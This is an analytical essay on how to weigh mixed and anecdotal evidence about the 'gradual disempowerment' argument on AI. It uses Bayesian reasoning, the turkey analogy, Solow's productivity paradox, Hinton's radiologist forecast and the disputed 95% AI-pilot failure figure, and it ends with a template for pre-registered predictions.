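A real effect usually produces mixed results when several studies test for it. If five independent studies each have 80% power, the chance that all five detect the effect is only about 33%. Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, use likelihood ratios to show that a set of significant and nonsignificant results often supports a real effect. According to the paper's abstract, this holds only when the studies have reasonable power and a low rate of false positives.

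The second requirement is hard to meet outside the laboratory. A 5% significance threshold limits false positives due to chance, but not those caused by interest rates, visa rules or the after-effects of a pandemic. With the reader's original inputs, one positive finding and one null from independent studies raise the probability of the early-effects version from 30% to 58%. If the indicators are ambiguous, so that other causes produce a positive finding 40% of the time, the same two results lower it slightly, to 27%. People who draw opposite conclusions from the same mixed record may both be reasoning correctly from different views about the confounders. It would help if they argued about the confounders directly.

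An impartial reader counts every result that she would have counted if it had come out the other way. If she dismisses the Danish null because chatbots were weak in 2024, the same objection applies to much of the fall in young people's employment, which happened while chatbots were equally weak. If she accepts the null but blames interest rates for the fall, there is still the question of whether rates would have affected exposed occupations so unequally.

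She should also ask how probable the whole pattern of results is under each explanation, rather than just counting results for and against. In Denmark, for example, junior jobs declined no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This makes direct replacement a less likely explanation, but does little to show whether the cause is employers' expectations of AI or a general slowdown in hiring.

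Selection can bias the record because researchers tend to study the places where something seems to have happened. Duvenaud described a version of this problem to 80,000 Hours. He and others are training language models only on text from before dates such as 1930, to test how well a forecasting method would have predicted later events. But most of the questions people think to ask about the past concern things that did happen. He said that if a visitor from the future asked whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, the question itself would make him start to worry. A result from an occupation that was already in the news for losing jobs should therefore carry less weight than the same result from a list of occupations drawn up in advance.

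### The turkey and the chicken

Duvenaud compares people to a turkey, which a farmer feeds every day until he kills it. Russell (1912) gives a similar, earlier example in *The Problems of Philosophy*, of a chicken whose keeper feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Russell used the chicken to show that we can be misled when we expect something to happen again merely because it has happened many times. He added that people and animals form such expectations anyway.

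The turkey's mistake is to feel safer after each meal. A kind farmer and one who plans to eat the turkey are equally likely to feed it, so the likelihood ratio of a meal is about 1, and so is the ratio of a hundred meals. By Bayes' rule, a turkey that started out thinking it had a 10% chance of being slaughtered should still think so after a hundred days of being fed.

Duvenaud goes a little further, saying that the meals are also evidence that the farmer is fattening the turkey. This can be true only if the meals make some third possibility less likely. Suppose the turkey thinks it equally likely that the farmer is kind, is fattening it or is neglectful, and that a neglectful farmer would feed it on half of all days. After ten days of regular meals, neglect is almost ruled out, and the probabilities of fattening and kindness have each risen from a third to about a half. Since neglect is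 also dangerous for a turkey, the total probability of danger has fallen from two thirds to about a half.

The analogy therefore shows that good treatment can be weak evidence of safety. It doesn't show that good treatment is evidence of danger.

The turkey story seems so ominous because the listener already knows, from farms rather than from the turkey's meals, that farmers kill turkeys. Nobody has watched an earlier civilisation hand its work to AI, so the fear has to come from the argument that people are treated well because they are needed. The analogy can't support that argument without assuming it. It also involves a farmer with a plan, while gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plan it.

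People can also investigate their situation in ways a turkey can't. A turkey that could read the farmer's order book would learn more from one page than from a year of meals. For people, the equivalent is to measure whether employers, armies and tax offices still need them, and whether anyone can reverse what AI decides. If both remain true, the comparison with the turkey is much weaker. If they become less true while living standards rise, Duvenaud will have been right to distrust living standards as evidence.

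### When rival theories predict the same near future

If an outcome is equally probable under two theories, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome favors neither. People who disagree about AI risk sometimes argue on this basis that quiet years can't settle anything, because both sides expected them.

Some rival camps expect much the same in the short run. The *AI 2027* forecasters think AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan regard it as a normal technology. Their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), sets out where they agree. Both camps expect AI to behave mostly like a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does. According to a summary of the essay, they expect AI to saturate existing benchmarks by about 2028 and still fail at some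 routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. That outcome would not favor either camp over the other, but a different outcome would count against both, relative to anyone who expected something else.

Defenders of the threshold version of gradual disempowerment can legitimately discount a lack of change so far if their mechanism predicts it. If people keep their influence for as long as they are needed, and AI can't yet replace most of their work, little should have changed by 2026. But the defenders should have made this prediction before the data came in. They also need to specify the level of AI ability at which they would expect people to lose influence.

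A theory that makes no definite prediction becomes less likely relative to a rival whose definite prediction comes true, even if nothing contradicts the vague theory. Suppose the next few years could be quiet, mildly disruptive or severely disruptive. The normal-technology view gives quiet years a probability of 80%. A theory that allows anything before the threshold, and spreads the probability equally, gives them 33%. If the years are quiet, the odds of the vague theory relative to the normal-technology view should fall to about 0.4 times what they were. They would stay the same only if both had given quiet years the same probability.

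If the reply is right, the risk principle implies that early positive findings can't support the threshold version either. If a null has the same probability under the threshold version and under "neither", so does a positive finding, because the probabilities of the two results must add up to 1 under each hypothesis. Someone who says that steady employment in 2026 is no evidence against the threshold version can't then present a fall in employment as evidence for it. Defenders of the threshold version have to rely on other evidence, such as how states with oil revenue treat their citizens, or on AI's progress towards the threshold.

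Some forecasters choose to risk being wrong. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic of *AI 2027* writes that being right "doesn't count" unless the predictions were registered publicly. One of the sceptic's predictions, that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027, is too vague to be clearly wrong. Another, that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself, is easier to show wrong.

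The equal-predictions reply is easiest to misuse when someone changes theories after seeing the result. The reader in the worked example started with 60% confidence in gradual disempowerment, half of it in the early-effects version. After a null result, she might say that she had always meant the threshold version, which the study doesn't test, and assign it the whole 60%. But the result only justifies raising her confidence in the threshold version from 30% to 36%, so she would have no evidence for the other 24 points.

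## Declaring the argument confirmed or refuted too early

People who declare gradual disempowerment confirmed or refuted too early often start from accurate facts. Some treat any layoff, new AI tool or attachment to a chatbot as the predicted loss of influence, without asking how common such things were before or what else could have caused them. Others conclude from steady employment or failed AI projects that the argument is wrong, although it is about much more capable systems.

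### Anecdotes as evidence of lost influence

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reported in October that researchers think the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now. A day later, Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) retold the story on the website Futurism and added that many people are already noticing the problem. As evidence, Landymore cites people mocking acquaintances who ask AI to do everything, calling them "meat proxies", and an AI-planned hike that left someone stranded on a dangerous mountain. Landymore also mentions signs of "cognitive surrender" among students, and presents AI taking over most jobs only as a more extreme possibility.

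Hikers got into trouble with bad maps and guidebooks long before AI. To find out whether AI has made this more common, someone would have to compare rescues per hiker before and after people began planning trips with chatbots. An increase would show bad advice but not lost influence, since a hiker can use a different guide next time. On the same day, EconoTimes more carefully described the wider loss of influence as "a possible future, not a measured outcome".

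People who know the argument well can also declare it confirmed too early. One of the paper's co-authors began publishing roundups of relevant news in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2* reports that at least six AI or AI-assisted artists entered the Billboard charts in two months, and concludes that "it's clear that a tipping point has arrived". It also says that people still wrote the lyrics for all the major successes. Billboard publishes dozens of charts, and a song can enter some of them with a few thousand sales, so six debuts might mean very little. AI's share of all listening would be more informative.

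The first *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* includes Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister in September 2025. According to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Diella was not really part of the government two weeks after the announcement, and a decree had made the prime minister responsible for it. In October, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) still found only an avatar that greeted visitors to a government website with simple answers. Kayser-Bril also notes that people have promoted AI replacements for politicians since at least 2017, so such an announcement is weak evidence of anything new. But he sees a serious risk of corruption if Diella takes charge of public procurement, as the government plans.

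The first roundup is a search for "obvious warning signs" and "rare glimmers of hope". A collection like this is useful for finding things to study, but it can't show a trend, because a ministry that considers using AI and decides against it rarely makes the news. A fairer method would be to pick 50 public agencies at random and record each year who makes their decisions.

A broad definition can also make confirmation too easy. According to *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, "disempowerment is already happening" whenever people lose influence over their lives or the systems they take part in, which includes life under an authoritarian regime. Disempowerment in this sense was already happening in 1900, so finding it today would not confirm a prediction about AI. The essay makes a more cautious claim about AI, calling chatbot addiction and automated surveillance a "mild preview".

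Some declines that look like effects of AI began before it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* cites a survey in which the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it can explain very little of that rise. The essay also cites a study of US policy between 1981 and 2002, which found that majorities usually lost when they disagreed with economic elites. A researcher who started measuring in 2023 might blame AI for both poor literacy and an unresponsive government.

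### Steady employment as a refutation

In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues against predictions of mass unemployment. It rejects the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, so that people must do less if AI does more, writing that this premise "defies everything we know about people, markets and economics". It accepts that AI will eliminate some tasks and roles and may already be doing so. The essay doesn't mention gradual disempowerment by name, but if it were right, much of the economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument would fail.

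The firm is right that human wants are not fixed, but new wants create jobs for people only if people can do the new work better or more cheaply than AI. Everything we know about markets comes from economies in which no machine could do most of both the old and the new work, so it doesn't show what happens when one can. People can also lose influence without losing their jobs. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that a labour market can stay "employed" while wages come under pressure, entry-level jobs disappear and owners of capital take most of the gains.

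The Washington Examiner's *The AI ‘job apocalypse’ that never came* relies on current data as well as history. It notes that Albert Einstein blamed automation for the Great Depression and that critics once expected the bicycle to ruin marriage rates and book sales. It counts cases as selectively as the roundups do, but with the opposite aim. A fair list would also include warnings that came true, such as those of the English hand-loom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as power looms spread. The headline's "never came" would be justified only if the forecast had a date that had passed.

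In *Don't Panic* (2026), the Competitive Enterprise Institute concedes that AI may be different but expects the economy to adapt as it did to earlier innovations. That record of adaptation is a good reason to start with a lower probability of disaster, but it isn't a test of what AI will do.

Early figures are also a poor guide to the size of later effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds modest effects on employment so far, and suggests that a likely reason is that labour markets adjust slowly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that can employ people, machines or both, in which unemployment can rise gradually as AI improves and then jump. If firms have already become either all-human or all-machine, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the all-human firms at once. The model shows only that this is possible,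 since the result depends on how AI's progress changes what firms can produce.

### Solow and the missing productivity

In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a July 1987 review of a book on the decline of American manufacturing, the economist Robert Solow remarked in passing that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*).

Solow was right about the statistics. US output per hour of work grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

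Economists offered many explanations. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several, including the possibility that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up only a small share of all capital. *The Productivity Payoff of Computers* (Bakos, 1998) reports an estimate that information technology accounted for 30% of *new* investment. Both can be true because firms replace computers every few years while buildings last for decades, so heavy spending on computers can leave them a small part of what a firm owns.

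US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high until about 2004. Economists attributed much of the increase to making and using computers. So Bakos and Triplett were still discussing the missing growth three or four years after growth had picked up. Anyone who concluded in 1994 that computers would never raise productivity was wrong almost immediately, but this became clear only after several more years of data.

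People often cite Solow's paradox as a reason to expect large effects from AI later. It shows that a real effect can follow a long series of null results, but people remember this case partly because productivity did eventually rise. Supersonic airliners also had patient supporters but never transformed travel. A productivity boom like that of the 1990s would not confirm gradual disempowerment, because the view of AI as a normal technology predicts one too.

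### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though a fuller quotation in Inside Story includes "It might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that none of the other experts on stage objected.

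The ten years have now passed. Hinton was roughly right about AI's ability to read images. According to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, and no other part of medicine uses it as much. But demand for radiologists did not fall. Data from the job site Indeed, cited in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, show more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025.

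Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, but got the direction right, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. An ageing population needs more scans, so reading each one faster with AI doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people needed.

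Radiology is good evidence that AI can match people at a job's central task without replacing them, at least for several years. CNN goes further in its headline, calling radiology the ultimate case study for why AI *won't* replace human workers. But radiology became famous because a forecast about it failed, so it is hardly typical. Looking at translators or illustrators might give a different impression.

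Some of the figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, but that is one unusually prominent employer. It also reports a forecast that the number of radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years, which is only about 0.8% a year. A forecast also can't refute Hinton's prediction the way actual employment can.

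### The 95% figure

In July 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues reported in *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They belong to or work with NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In August, Estrada wrote in Fortune (*MIT report*, 2025) that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing. The figure alarmed investors, and people commonly cited it to argue that AI was overhyped.

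The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% without a successful implementation therefore includes the 80% that had never run a pilot. As Wiblin (2026) points out, a quarter of those that had run one succeeded.

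Even that correction is uncertain. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, about ten organisations had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. With three successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

The report also set a high standard for success, counting a tool only if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Its appendix defines success more loosely, as use beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot and acknowledge that this may have been too soon. They treated general chatbots separately, although 40% of organisations had implemented those successfully and employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work.

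Challapally and colleagues mainly blame tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a firm's work. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes the problem as people and organisations not knowing how to use AI. The difference matters for testing disempowerment, because better AI would quickly fix the tools' limitations, while organisations might take years to learn how to use AI. Wiblin notes that all four researchers work on the kind of AI agents the report recommends, which gives them an interest in blaming existing tools.

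Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed and suggest that AI has benefited some companies but not others. S&P Global (2025) found that 46% of companies saw no strong positive impact from generative AI on any of their objectives, while 19% saw a strong positive impact on most of their objectives. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before full use had risen from 17% to 42%. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit. These surveys ask different questions, so their results can't be combined into a trend.

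None of them measures human influence. A company can become dependent on AI that doesn't increase its profits, just as it can become dependent on an expensive supplier. The NANDA report itself contains some evidence of AI replacing human work. Some companies had used AI to cut between 5 and 20% of their customer support and administrative processing work, and more than 80% of executives in technology and media expected to hire fewer people within 24 months. Anyone can check that expectation in mid-2027.

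### The costs of each mistake

Acting on a false alarm can do lasting damage. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, as Hinton advised, five graduating classes would be missing by now. Hospitals kept training radiologists, but a doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. A false alarm about disempowerment could cause part of the harm it warns of, since people who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it. A false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning, even one with better evidence.

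Waiting for proof can make a technology harder to change. Collingridge (1980) describes this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The social control of technology*. Early in a technology's development, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know what harm the technology does, it is so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in the technology grow up around it and obstruct control.

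Gradual disempowerment would make the dilemma worse. A government that learns late that a chemical is poisonous can still ban it, but people who learn late that they have lost influence over their government have also lost the means of correcting the mistake.

Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if proved wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting. For example, a tax office could keep some staff who process returns by hand and sign contracts that let it change AI suppliers. It would lose little if the alarm proved false. Closing a training programme is much harder to undo, so it requires stronger evidence.

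High stakes can justify a precaution without making the danger more likely. Suppose the tax office can keep its reserve staff for $4 million. If the office came to depend on AI that then failed, it would lose $100 million, and the reserve staff would halve that loss. If the chance of failure is 10%, the staff save $5 million on average and are worth keeping. If it is 5%, they save only $2.5 million and are not. Doubling the possible loss to $200 million would make them worth keeping without changing the 5% chance of failure.

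People mistake each question for the other. Lichtenberg (2026) reports a16z's verdict in the headline, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. Bad economics would be a reason to think a forecast is false, but an unhelpful forecast can still be true.

### A prediction written in advance

Hinton's forecast had a date, but it combined a claim about what AI could do with advice that made sense only if hospitals would need fewer people. His critics judged it mostly by employment, and his defenders can point to AI's performance. Splitting a prediction into separate written claims would avoid this ambiguity. The prediction should also include the outcomes expected under rival views. The Carnegie Endowment does something similar for AI and jobs, identifying where optimists and pessimists disagree to work out which indicators policymakers should track.

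The table gives a template for such predictions, filled in with illustrative numbers for programmers who let AI review their team's code. Software is a good place to start because, according to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), software firms adopted AI early and changes in how people check work show up there sooner than elsewhere.

| Part of the form | What it should specify | Example |
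|---|---|---|
| Claim | One link of the argument, worded so that it could be false | Programmers who delegate code review to AI become worse at doing it unaided, and don't quickly recover |
| Triggering condition | The AI use or ability that must come first, measured separately from the outcome | For a year, AI approves at least 80% of a team's code changes without anyone reading them |
| Indicator | What researchers will measure, and the comparison | Share of planted errors that programmers find without AI, compared with teams that still review code themselves |
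| Size | The smallest effect that would matter | A fall of 10 percentage points relative to the comparison teams |
| Time window | When the measurements happen | At the start, after 12 months, and after four more weeks of unaided practice |
| What rivals expect | A separate prediction for each view | Early-effects version: a fall of at least 10 points that mostly remains after practice. Normal technology: a smaller fall, or one that practice mostly reverses. Threshold version: no definite prediction |
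| What would lower confidence | A result agreed in advance | An estimated fall of less than 3 points, or a larger one that practice mostly reverses |

Researchers would assign teams to the two groups at random, so that teams that already dislike reviewing code don't all end up delegating it. With 25 teams in each group and a standard deviation of 12 points in the teams' score changes, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. An estimated fall of less than 3 points would then rule out a true fall of 10 at the usual 95% level, and an estimate above 7 would rule out zero. An estimate between 3 and 7 would rule out neither, and the researchers should agree beforehand to call it inconclusive.

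The practice period matters because even people who think AI is a normal technology expect some unused skills to fade. If four weeks of practice restores most of what the programmers lost, the team could go back to doing its own reviews fairly easily, so delegating them hasn't made it dependent in the sense that the disempowerment argument requires.

If the teams assigned to use AI still read most of the code, they haven't met the triggering condition, so the result shouldn't count for or against the claim.
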